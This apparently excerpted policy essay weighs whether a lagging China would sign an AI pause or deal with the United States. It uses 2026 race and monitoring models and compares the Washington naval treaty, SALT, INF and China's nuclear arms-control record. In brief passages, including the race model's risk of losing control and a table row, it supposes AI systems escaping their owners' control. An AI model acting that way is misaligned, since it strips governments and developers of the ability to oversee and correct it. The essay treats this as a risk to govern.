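*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), by a group mostly at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, appears to contradict this. It finds that a wider gap makes the leader more willing to pause. In its model, each state either pauses or races towards superintelligence, with a 15 per cent risk of losing control of it. If its rival pauses, a state prefers to pause too only when the harm from losing control, divided by the value of winning safely, is above a threshold. With the paper's values for a winner-takes-all race in which the technology holds few surprises, its formulas give a threshold of about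 1.6 for both states when they are level. If the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning, its threshold falls almost to 0 and the follower's rises to about 3.1.

The two results differ because the effect of a wider gap depends on the kind of deal. When both states pause in this model, the leader keeps its advantage and will probably still win. A pause is therefore much like the deal that locks in the lead, which appeals to the leader and deters the follower, whereas a fair deal does the opposite.

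The follower's fear is also decisive in the Leuven model, because the follower has the higher threshold. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing and that a moratorium may be closer than people think. But apart from the Bletchley declaration, which China signed, their evidence is mostly from the West, including open letters, an executive order by President Biden, and polls of Americans.

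Research on unsafe races gives some reason to doubt premise 4. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players in a simplified race were more likely to choose a faster but unsafe option when they were behind. The players were individuals, so the result is only suggestive about governments. But it fits the Leuven finding that the laggard is more tempted to race, and it suggests that controls which push China further back could make its laboratories less careful.

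Close races are dangerous too. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early formal model of the problem in 2016. According to Roussel and colleagues, it showed that teams that know too much about a rival's progress spend less on safety, making a catastrophe more likely. In the Leuven model, the temptation to cut corners is strongest when the two states are nearly level. A wider gap may make the leader more careful but the follower less so, and whether it would make the race as a whole safer is unclear.

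A clearer advantage of a bigger lead is that it makes an agreement easier to keep. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind. In the model, about 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this help fades as the gap narrows. The follower would therefore need 12 months to overtake a leader that had stopped, which gives the leader up to a year to discover that the follower is secretly continuing and resume its own work.

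The less time the leader has to respond to cheating, the more intensive the monitoring must be. Under Gan's assumed payoffs, the two countries need a system that would report a secret programme at a rate of at least 0.383/*T* per month, where *T* is the number of months available for a response. With 12 months, the system needs to catch a cheat in time only 32 per cent of the time, because a cheat who is caught ends up back in the race, which is worse for it than the agreement. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months even from six months behind, and monitoring would need to be about 2.7 times as intensive as with 12 months.

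This supports part of Chris McGuire's case for tighter controls, since a wider lead gives Washington more time to respond to cheating. It also counts against offering chips in exchange for a pause, because the chips would make the pause harder to police. But in Gan's model each country gets an equal share of control from cooperating, however large the gap between them, so the model does not test whether a follower would sign a deal that kept it behind.

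Theory suggests that a bigger American lead would make China more likely to accept a deal that preserves that lead, provided that Chinese leaders take the danger of AI seriously and can bear the loss of face. A bigger lead also makes the United States less likely to offer China a fair deal.

### Will a follower sign before it catches up?

The opposite claim is that China will sign nothing until it has caught up. This also needs several premises:

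1. Any agreement signed now would freeze the gap.
2. China expects to catch up.
3. Waiting costs China little.

Premise 1 is false for duties such as incident reporting, and in the example the follower accepts a fair deal at every level of risk. The claim is plausible only for an equal freeze or terms that lock in the American lead.

For an agreement of that kind, premises 2 and 3 make a strong argument for waiting. Suppose China can sign the poor deal, worth 0.35, now or wait, in which case it will get the fair deal if it catches up and can still have the poor one if it doesn't. If it thinks there is a 10 per cent risk of a catastrophe in the meantime, it should wait if it sees at least a 6 per cent chance of catching up. If it puts the risk at 50 per cent, it should wait only if it thinks that chance is above 54 per cent. The calculation assumes that the poor deal will still be on offer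 later, and a Chinese government that doubted this would have more reason to sign now.

China may also want the prize less than the argument assumes. Rendall and colleagues write that it does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If winning were worth 1 to China instead of 1.5, racing at a 25 per cent risk would be worth 0.33, so China would accept even the deal that locks in the lead. Roussel and colleagues similarly find that a joint pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller. They note that this agrees with earlier work by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman and by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, who modelled technology races between states.

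The best theoretical support for the claim comes from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a study of companies whose results the two economists think might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, two rivals choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. A disaster that ruins both becomes possible once the more advanced rival's AI gets ahead of safety research. When the danger is low, both race. When it is high, racing at full speed is not a stable outcome, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival did not. At intermediate levels of danger, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each expects the other to do.

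Under restraint in this model, the follower develops at full speed while the leader holds to the safe pace, and once they are level they move forward together. The leader gives up its lead in return for the follower's later restraint. In one example, a leader that slows down for a rival that will keep racing anyway gets 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would get from racing at once. Slowing down benefits the leader only if it expects the follower to join in after catching up.

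On this view, a follower that wants to catch up before accepting limits may be acting in good faith. But the result depends on the assumption that only the leading developer creates danger, which is unrealistic for AI, as Kimi K3's hacking ability showed. American policy also rules out this kind of bargain for now, because Washington intends to keep its lead.

Waiting may also let governments learn how dangerous the technology is, a benefit that a simple race model leaves out. Fudenberg and Koh mention a 2022 model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe in which waiting allows further learning. If the evidence of danger grows while China catches up, both governments will find an agreement more attractive.

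However, China might find an agreement harder to keep if it waited for parity. Gan concludes that a pause between equally capable countries can hold only if a country that cheated would need a long lead, about seven months in his main example, before it could do decisive harm. If a shorter lead were enough, the burden of the monitoring needed to deter cheating would outweigh the agreement's benefits to either side.

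## Arms control between unequal rivals: naval treaties and the Cold War

Unequal rivals bargained over weapons several times in the twentieth century, and the weaker side usually asked for some form of equality. Equality meant very different things in four of these negotiations, from a seat among the great powers to an identical ceiling on missiles. The stronger side found some forms much easier to grant than others.

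### Japan and the 5:5:3 ratio

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were all building costly battleships. They met with several other countries in Washington in November 1921, and the following February the three of them signed a naval treaty with France and Italy. It capped the total tonnage of each country's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3, while France and Italy could each have 175,000 (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922).

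The ratio was close to the relative strength of the fleets left after scrapping. Japan kept ten capital ships totalling 301,320 tons, 60 per cent of the American total of 500,650. The gap in money and shipbuilding capacity was much wider. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and a member of Japan's delegation, reasoned that mutual limits would shrink the American fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Japan could not have achieved that by building more ships, so even an unequal treaty was better for it than no treaty.

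Japan had wanted 70 per cent of American tonnage. It accepted 60 in return for limits on American and British bases in the western Pacific, as The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* explains. Article XIX of the treaty froze fortifications and naval bases in places such as Guam, the Philippines and Hong Kong, and in Japan's own outlying islands, including Taiwan. Hawaii and Singapore were exempt. Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, gave up little, because he expected Congress to refuse peacetime money for big bases in Guam and the Philippines anyway. But without those bases the American fleet would have struggled to fight near Japan early in a war, and the treaty left Japan with the dominant navy in the western Pacific.

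Some Americans noticed Japan's real gains at once. A critic in Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* (1922) complained that the dispute over the ratio had hidden them. The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, says that codebreakers in New York had learned that Japan would accept less tonnage than its negotiators were demanding. Japan had equal standing at the table, but it might have got slightly more if its rival had not known its lowest acceptable offer.

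The treaty also offered Japan status. At Versailles in 1919, Japan had proposed a racial equality clause for the League of Nations covenant, and President Woodrow Wilson blocked it by requiring a unanimous vote. In *Japan's Status-Driven Restraint Despite Racial Humiliation, 1921–1936*, Oh (2025) argues that even after this humiliation, Japan's civilian and military leaders agreed to accept an inferior navy in exchange for recognition as a civilised great power. They also needed foreign loans to industrialise.

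This consensus survived the American immigration law of 1924, which shut out Japanese immigrants completely. Oh dates its collapse to the early 1930s, when the Depression discredited the government's whole approach, including its foreign policy. The navy had already been divided for years. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) describes strong opposition to the limits among officers of the Naval General Staff, which ended in a "violent collision" within the navy over the 1930 London Naval Treaty.

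In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice needed to end the Washington treaty. Its ambassador, Saito, explained in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that Japan wanted to discontinue "the ratio system" and that none of the other powers had agreed to its request to give notice jointly. The foreign ministry in Tokyo called for a "common upper limit" in place of ratios, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive. The ministry argued that the development of warships and aircraft had made the old inequality unsafe for Japan.

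Cordell Hull, the US secretary of state, replied in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934* (1934). He accepted "absolute equality" in national security but rejected equality of armament because countries had different defensive needs. His objection was reasonable, since the United States had two oceans to defend and equal tonnage would have given Japan a large advantage in its own waters. But his principle also preserved American superiority, and he offered no way to calculate how many ships equal security required.

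Matsudaira Tsuneo, the Japanese ambassador in London, said in 1934 that the real cause of Japanese hostility to the ratio was resentment of the 1924 American immigration law, which the Japanese saw as branding them an inferior race. President Franklin Roosevelt called this a "smoke screen". Matsudaira's own record gives Roosevelt some support, because he negotiated the 1930 compromise with the Americans six years after the law passed. Oh's explanation fits the timing better. The insult made the ratio easy to attack, but the attack succeeded only after the politicians who defended the treaty lost their authority.

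Japan's delegates walked out of a naval conference in London on 15 January 1936, and the Washington Naval Treaty lapsed at the end of that year. The U.S. Naval Institute reports that American and British leaders were not alarmed because they were convinced they could win an arms race. The treaty's limits on battleships had held for more than a decade, while navies competed in cruisers, for which it set a maximum size but no total.

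### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, the US representative to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that an international authority control atomic energy everywhere. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

Baruch had adapted an earlier official plan that did not address enforcement. He insisted that violators face "immediate and certain" punishment, which no member of the Security Council could veto, according to OSTI, an information office of the US Department of Energy. The veto was one of the few areas where the Soviet Union already had full formal equality with the United States, and Baruch was asking the Soviets to give it up on the most important military question of the day.

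Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed a convention banning the production and possession of atomic weapons. Countries would destroy their stocks first and work out controls afterwards. Each proposal put the main risk on the other side. If the United States had stopped halfway through Baruch's stages, it would still have had its bombs and would have learned a great deal about Soviet mines and laboratories. If the Soviet Union had stopped halfway through Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs with no way of knowing whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

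The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes documents from Stalin's files that show how carefully Moscow managed this position. A scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, warned in October that the Soviet side looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov told the UN General Assembly that month that the American plan was a device for keeping the atomic monopoly. In November, after American criticism, he proposed adding permanent international inspection, and Stalin approved. The inspectors would work within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

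The commission endorsed Baruch's proposals in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further. The two sides still disagreed about the order of steps in November 1948, when a Soviet directive rejected a proposed system of production quotas unless it came with a ban on the weapons.

A fairer sequence would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. American interest was also fading, and the Carnegie Endowment (2005) blames the failure on both Soviet opposition and growing American confidence that the country's superiority would last. The American monopoly lasted four years, until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

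### SALT I and the Soviet claim to "equal security"

When the United States and the Soviet Union opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in 1969, the Soviets had nearly caught up in the number of long-range missiles. In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a treaty limiting missile defences and a five-year Interim Agreement on long-range missiles. The Interim Agreement barred both sides from starting new silos, which left the United States with 1,054 and the Soviet Union with 1,618, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. The United States accepted about 65 per cent of the Soviet total, a lower share than Japan had sought from the Americans in naval talks half a century earlier.

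The United States could accept the lower number because it was not building any more silos, while the Soviet Union was. The United States was also ahead in bombers, which the agreement did not cover, and in fitting missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target (MIRVed missiles). According to a history published by the Aerospace Corporation (2021), people saw the agreement as a "holding action" to provide time for further talks, and the Soviet figure is an estimate. The agreement contains no silo totals. Each side relied on its own satellites to check the other, and both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

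The agreement does give numbers for missiles on submarines, but the two governments disagreed in writing about why those numbers were fair. Its protocol, which FAS's *Interim Agreement* (1972) reproduces, allowed 710 American launchers and 950 Soviet ones. Vladimir Semenov, the chief Soviet negotiator, put on record that this only partly made up for the strategic imbalance. He counted the submarines of America's NATO allies, which brought the Western total to as many as 800 launchers, and claimed the right to build more if the allies did. He also wanted the United States to close its missile-submarine bases abroad. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, replied that Washington did not accept these points. Both men repeated their statements on 26 May, the day their leaders signed.

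The Soviet Union argued that equal numbers of weapons would not make the two countries equally safe, because it faced several nuclear powers and American forces close to its borders. This is a fair use of the idea of equal security, and the freeze on Pacific bases had given Japan a similar benefit. But the argument has no obvious limit. A country that wants to be as strong as all its possible enemies combined needs to be stronger than each of them, which leaves each of them less secure.

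### The Jackson amendment and Vladivostok

Many Americans noticed only that the Soviet numbers were higher. Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator who distrusted the Soviet Union, proposed an amendment asking the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to levels of intercontinental forces "inferior to the limits provided for the Soviet Union". The Senate passed it 56 to 35 in September 1972 (Michael Krepon, *The Jackson Amendment*, Arms Control Wonk, 2009).

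Jackson kept changing how he wanted to measure equality between the two sides. On 3 August he asked for equal numbers of land-based and sea-based missiles. A week later he wanted to take account of throw-weight, the load a missile can carry, in which Soviet missiles had the advantage. In September he included bombers, in which the United States was ahead. Krepon thinks the amendment was hard to vote against and let Jackson set himself up as the judge of any later treaty.

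Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev agreed on equal ceilings at Vladivostok in November 1974. Each country could have up to 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers, and could put multiple warheads on up to 1,320 of the missiles. Ford later told the press that the limits were "firm and equal", according to a transcript from the Ford Library.

The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* shows how the two leaders reached this outcome. Brezhnev wanted to ban bombers from carrying missiles with a range of over 3,000 kilometres. Ford said he could accept this if the Soviet Union put multiple warheads on no more than 200 of its heavy missiles. Brezhnev objected that the trade broke "the principle of equal security", because bombers carrying such missiles could reach every part of his country. His ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, conceded to his own colleagues that the Soviet Union would not want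 more than 200 of the heavy missiles with multiple warheads anyway. But Brezhnev would not give up the right to build more, so the two leaders dropped both limits, which Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, said seemed to be a win for weapons designers.

The United States also agreed to send a letter saying it did not intend to use its base at Rota, in Spain, for nuclear-armed submarines after 1983. This met part of Semenov's earlier demand about foreign bases without changing the equal totals that Congress would look at.

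The joint statement said that the new agreement would rest on "the principle of equality and equal security" (Ford Library, 1974). A communiqué from the Moscow summit earlier that year, which the United Nations circulated, had also used the phrase "equal security". Forty years earlier an American had used almost the same words to defend unequal fleets, but the Soviet Union was now using them to ask for compensation on top of equal numbers. Washington could accept the phrase because it did not commit either side to a way of calculating what equal security required.

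In 1979 Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty, which built on the Vladivostok ceilings. Senator Henry Jackson thought it was badly deficient, and the Senate never ratified it. Both governments said they would respect its limits anyway, but the United States abandoned that commitment in 1986, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*.

### The INF Treaty

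In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. The United States had no comparable land-based missiles there, so the richer country was behind on this measure. In December 1979 NATO decided to deploy 572 American missiles in Europe from 1983 and to offer talks in the meantime.

In 1981 Ronald Reagan proposed that neither side have land-based intermediate-range missiles. The two sides would have ended up equal, but the Soviet Union would have had to scrap hundreds of missiles already in place, while the United States would only have had to cancel planned deployments. Moscow refused, saying that a balance already existed if one counted British and French missiles and NATO's aircraft, much as the Soviet negotiator Vladimir Semenov had counted allied submarines in 1972. When the first American missiles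 arrived in November 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks.

The talks resumed in 1985, the year Mikhail Gorbachev took power. He later dropped the demand to count British and French weapons, and in February 1987 he stopped making a deal on these missiles conditional on limits to American missile defence. He and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty that December. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the United States had destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846. Inspectors from each country visited the other's missile bases and kept a permanent watch outside one of its plants. The total ban made their job easier, because finding a single missile would have proved a violation.

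People still disagree about why the Soviet Union accepted in 1987 what it had refused in 1981. Supporters of Reagan's policy credit NATO's deployment of missiles that could strike Soviet territory within minutes. Until then, the United States had nothing in this category to trade. Others credit Gorbachev, who wanted to cut military spending and doubted that the Soviet Union could become safer by making its neighbours less safe. He also agreed to scrap shorter-range missiles, of which the Soviet Union had far more.

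The sequence of events partly supports both sides of the argument. The Soviets walked out of talks over the American deployment, then signed a treaty under a different leader, so strength alone does not explain the result. But Gorbachev would probably have found it harder to give up 1,846 missiles if the United States had been giving up none. Reagan also offered to destroy all the missiles he had deployed. Anyone who cites the INF Treaty as a model for bargaining with China from a position of strength has to account for this offer, since Washington now says it intends to keep its lead in AI.

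The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty lasted until August 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. American officials also complained that the treaty did not bind China.

### What carries over to AI

Japan in 1922 and the United States in 1972 both signed arms agreements that set lower limits for them than for their rivals. The American case is less striking, because the United States was ahead in other weapons, but together the two cases weaken the claim that a country that is behind will sign nothing until it catches up. The one negotiation that failed outright, in 1946, concerned the American monopoly on atomic weapons. The American lead in AI, about half a year on most measures, is closer to the naval gap than to that monopoly.

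Japan and the United States also each got something outside the quantity being limited. A freeze on bases made Japan's smaller fleet safer, and the 1972 agreement left out American bombers. China might similarly accept a rule that leaves its models behind American ones if Washington restrained itself in another way that made China safer, such as promising not to use its best hacking models against Chinese hospitals or power grids. Such a promise would be much harder to check than a freeze on building docks in Guam.

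The order of steps remains a problem, because either American companies accept audits first or China acts on safety before it gets any chips. Smaller steps would limit the losses of whichever side goes first, but they would not settle which side that is.

Domestic critics will probably focus on any limit that is lower for their own side, as the U.S. Senate and the Japanese Naval General Staff did. If a published agreement allowed Chinese companies three-fifths as much compute as American companies, critics in Beijing could easily attack it, whatever China received in return. Censorship would keep most of this criticism out of the newspapers, but the opponents who mattered in Japan were serving officers.

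Limits on one thing also push competition towards others. Navies turned to cruisers after 1922, and both superpowers put more warheads on each missile after 1972. If governments capped chips or the compute used in training, companies would work harder to get better models from the same compute.

### Where AI differs from weapons

| | Warships and missiles | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Satellites can find silos, and inspectors can count missiles | No agreed unit; estimates of the gap run from near equality to sixteenfold |
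| Pace | A battleship takes years to build | The best models change within months |
| Ownership | Governments own the weapons | Private companies own most of the leading models |
| Disposal | A scrapped ship or missile is gone | Copies of a model may survive, and nobody can recall an open one |
| Other uses | Almost none | The same chips and models serve shops, hospitals and offices |
| Danger to the owner | Mainly accidents and retaliation | The system may also escape its owner's control |

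Only the last of these differences makes agreement easier. A government that fears losing control of its own AI has a reason to hold back even if doing so helps its rival, whereas Japan had no reason to fear its own battleships.

Chips are the nearest equivalent in AI to missile silos. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments could verify limits on AI training because the chips are expensive and specialised, and training a frontier model takes thousands of them. But it also notes that the models companies can train with a given amount of compute rapidly become more capable, so a fixed limit goes out of date, as Liu Chong warned. Japan made a similar complaint about ships and aircraft in 1934, twelve years after signing the Washington treaty. A limit on AI training could become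 outdated within a year or two.

The speed of AI development also affects the talks. SALT I took two and a half years to negotiate, about five times as long as the current American lead over China in AI. The negotiators could take that long because missile silos are slow to build and easy to see, so both sides knew roughly what the balance would be when they signed. If American and Chinese officials set a ratio based on today's models, it could be out of date by the time they finished.

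Private ownership of the technology is only partly new to arms control. Many shipyards were private in 1922, and the Washington treaty made governments responsible for what they built. Any warship built for a country outside the treaty had to stay within the same size limits, and the government had to report the contract and the date work began. But only navies bought battleships, so the yards depended on governments for that work. Frontier AI companies have millions of customers, raise their own money and employ most of the people who understand the technology. Reagan could order the destruction of 846 missiles because the US government owned them. A president who signed a limit on AI models would need laws or licences to make American companies obey it, and Beijing would want to know whether Congress would approve them.

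## China's own record in nuclear arms control

China stayed out of the nuclear agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union made during the Cold War. It has since signed or ratified more than 20 multilateral arms control treaties, but none of them limits how many nuclear weapons it may have. China has been the weaker nuclear power throughout, so this record is the most direct evidence of what it will sign while it is behind.

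### The 1963 test ban

On 25 July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in Moscow to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. All three already had the bomb and could go on testing underground. China was about fifteen months from its first explosion, and underground tests are much harder for a country new to nuclear testing. The ban was therefore a much greater obstacle to China than to the three countries that wrote it.

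Beijing had warned Moscow not to take on obligations on China's behalf. Within a week of the agreement, the Chinese government called the treaty a "dirty fraud" that would strengthen a three-power monopoly and bind the hands of threatened countries, according to Taiwan Today. It objected that the three powers could still make, stockpile and use nuclear weapons. It proposed a conference of heads of government on abolishing them, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*.

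China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964. The Chinese government (1964) said that it could not "remain idle" while the American threat grew, and that it would not have needed the weapon if the nuclear powers had agreed to ban it.

In 1966 an American ambassador asked whether China would consider a mutual promise, linked to the test ban, not to use nuclear weapons first. The *People's Daily* called this a fraud to lure China into the treaty, according to a news agency report in Papers Past's *Limited Test Ban*. China had already made the promise on its own, but it refused to tie that promise to a treaty it had no part in writing. In 1994 it proposed a no-first-use treaty to the other nuclear powers.

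China never joined the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, but it held its last atmospheric test in 1980 and announced in 1986 that it would hold no more. By then it could test underground, so it could follow the treaty's ban on atmospheric tests while giving up little and without signing.

### Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 may keep their weapons, and all other members promise never to get any. China's 1964 test qualified it to keep its weapons, but it condemned the treaty as discriminatory for years and joined only in March 1992.

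Joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required little of China. It promised not to help other countries get nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, without a deadline. It did not have to cut its arsenal or open it to inspectors. In return it gained legal recognition as one of five nuclear powers, under a treaty that barred its neighbours Japan and South Korea from getting nuclear weapons. Joining also helped China at a time when it was under Western sanctions for the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. France was joining too, so staying out would have left China the only one of the five outside the treaty.

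China evidently objected less to an unequal treaty once it shared in the privilege. It now complains about exclusive clubs in AI, but if Washington offered rules that let American and Chinese companies keep building frontier models while everyone else held back, Beijing might find them easier to accept than its speeches at the United Nations suggest.

### A test ban signed while behind

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would have required a greater sacrifice from China. By the usual counts, China had conducted 45 nuclear tests, compared with 1,030 by the United States and 715 by the Soviet Union. Countries use tests to develop warheads small and light enough to fit several on one missile, and to check the computer models that replace testing. A ban on all tests would leave China with a small fraction of the test data the United States has.

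During the Geneva talks, China said it wanted a "fair, reasonable and verifiable" test ban treaty within the year, but it kept testing. Its *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (1996) announced a test on 8 June 1996 and restated China's support for a ban. According to Hinman's *Call for nuclear test ban treaty*, China tested again on 29 July and began a moratorium the next day. It signed the treaty that September. It apparently finished the tests it most needed and then accepted a freeze, though it was still far behind in testing experience.

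China also bargained over verification, seeking to make on-site inspections hard to start while Washington wanted them to be easy. They settled on requiring 30 of the 51 votes on the treaty's council. China dropped its demand that the treaty allow explosions for peaceful purposes such as excavation.

Hinman also reports that India criticised the Western nuclear powers for pressing developing countries to sign while refusing to set a timetable for destroying their own weapons. India thought this would force the developing world to accept the existing monopoly. China had made the same argument in 1963, but now it belonged to the group India was criticising.

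Neither China nor the United States has ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has never entered into force. The US Senate voted it down in 1999. China says it still supports the treaty and honours its moratorium on testing, and it has had six monitoring stations certified since 2016. The United States now alleges that China has resumed testing, and officials from the two countries met quietly this year to discuss the charge, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Inspectors could help settle the matter, but no country can request an inspection until the treaty is in force.

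### "Not at the same level"

The United States has pressed China since 2019 to join its nuclear talks with Russia. In June 2020 Marshall Billingslea, the American envoy, invited China to a round in Vienna. Beijing declined the next day, according to the Arms Control Association's *No Progress Toward Extending New START*. Billingslea urged it to reconsider, arguing that a country seeking great-power status had to behave like a great power.

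On 8 July Fu Cong, then head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, told reporters that China "would be happy to participate the next day" if Washington agreed to cut its arsenal to the size of China's. He added that "we know that's not going to happen" (Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Arms Control Working Groups Meet*). When the State Department welcomed Beijing's willingness to talk, the foreign ministry said Washington was distorting China's position and called the proposed three-way talks a "political trick" (Global Times' *US 'trilateral negotiations' a 'political trick'*).

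Fu's offer was a refusal, but it set a measurable standard. In 2020 the United States had about 6,000 warheads, counting retired ones, and China had roughly 300, so Washington would have had to destroy 95 per cent of its arsenal to reach China's level. In January 2026 the United States had 5,042 warheads, Russia 5,420 and China 620, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) figures cited in UA.News' *China calls participation in disarmament talks unfair*. The American arsenal has gone from about 20 times the size of China's to about eight times, mostly because China has doubled its own.

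China's argument against equal limits is based on how few of its warheads might survive an attack. China promises not to use nuclear weapons first, so it relies on having enough left to strike back. If a surprise attack destroyed nine-tenths of each side's usable warheads, the United States would still have about 370 and China about 60, based on figures in Portal Obronny's *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*, a Polish analysis. American missile defences might then stop many of the 60, which is one reason China and Russia jointly condemned Trump's planned "Golden Dome" defence system in May, as the South China Morning Post reported. A freeze would prevent China from building a larger margin.

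Verifying a freeze would be another drawback for China, because disclosing where its missiles are would show an attacker where to aim. The United States would take the same risk, but it has several times as many warheads and could better absorb losses. Portal Obronny concludes that China's resistance to ceilings and data exchange follows from its doctrine, so a better offer would not remove it.

The United States replies that this argument sets no arsenal size at which China would join arms control talks. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) finds that China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country and could have at least as many intercontinental missiles as Russia or the United States by about 2030. Beijing describes its forces as the minimum it needs, whether it has 300 warheads or 620. But China's strongest evidence also comes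 from SIPRI, which notes that even 1,000 warheads in 2030 would be only about a quarter of the current American or Russian stockpile.

China's refusal to join nuclear disarmament talks with the United States and Russia has hardly changed. In August 2025, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the Chinese and American nuclear forces were "not at the same level at all", as quoted in Telegraph India's *China says trilateral nuclear disarmament talks with US, Russia 'unreasonable'*. In February 2026, when New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired, the ministry expressed regret and urged Washington to respond constructively to Russia's offer to keep observing its limits. It also said that China would not join disarmament talks "at this stage", according to The Straits Times' *Expiration of US-Russia arms treaty regrettable, says China*. China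 had benefited from the treaty because it restrained two stronger powers without placing any obligations on China.

### Taiwan and the suspension of 2024

China and the United States held a rare official meeting on nuclear arms control in November 2023, the same month Biden and Xi agreed to open talks on AI. There was no second meeting. In July 2024 China's foreign ministry said it was holding off on the next round because American arms sales to Taiwan had damaged the political atmosphere.

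China broke off the nuclear consultations over Taiwan, a tactic diplomats call linkage, which means making progress on one subject depend on the other side's conduct in another. Taiwan was not on the agenda of the consultations, and China did not say that the consultations themselves had treated it unfairly. China lost little by breaking them off, since Washington was the side that wanted to learn about the Chinese build-up.

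The suspension affected only the officials' meetings. Four months later, with the nuclear talks still suspended, Xi agreed with Biden in Lima that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Xi was still making promises after China had cut off the talks in which experts might have worked out what they meant.

If Beijing postponed the AI session due on 27 November 2026 because of the new chip rule, that would be a similar case. But in 2024 the ministry announced that it was suspending the nuclear talks and gave its reason, so its silence about the AI session is somewhat weak evidence against this explanation. China also wants more from the AI talks than it did from the nuclear ones, including chips and access to American models, so it would lose more by walking out.

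### The white paper of November 2025

China's State Council Information Office published *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* on 27 November 2025. It was the third such paper, after those of 1995 and 2005, and the first official statement on nuclear policy since the world learned of China's rapid build-up, according to the University of Padua Human Rights Centre's *The Chinese white paper on arms control in the "new era"*.

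In a policy document on arms control, the Chinese government repeats that the countries with the largest arsenals must first make "drastic and substantive reductions". It says all nuclear-weapon states should join negotiations "when conditions are ripe", but does not define "ripe". Table.Media's *Arms control* (2025) notes that the document contains no commitment to limit any specific weapon.

The Chinese government argues that states should decide what to disclose according to their own circumstances, and that transparency about intentions matters most. American officials want information about silos and warheads, which China's no-first-use pledge does not cover. China could apply the same reasoning to AI by publishing its principles for safe development and regarding that as transparency, while the United States asked for test results.

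But China does accept inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention. By the end of 2024 it had received 701 inspections, more than any other member, and 508 of them were at civilian industrial sites. The inspectors work for an international organisation and the rules apply to every member, so China is not answering to the United States. China also wants a binding verification protocol for the treaty banning biological weapons, an idea that the United States rejected in 2001. This record makes it less likely that Cai Cuihong's objection to foreign audits of AI models reflects a general refusal of inspection. China might treat an international inspectorate differently from an American one. But the comparison is limited because China was not trying to catch up with anyone in chemical weapons, and a visit to a chemical plant reveals less of strategic value than a visit to an AI laboratory.

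In the white paper's section on military AI, the government says that people must keep control of the relevant weapons and bear final responsibility for their use. It calls for a universal governance framework, with talks under the United Nations, and for the removal of deliberate technological barriers, which in Chinese usage includes the chip controls. It also says that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race". China has doubled its warheads despite a very similar older promise never to enter a nuclear arms race. The section does not mention the Lima statement of a year earlier.

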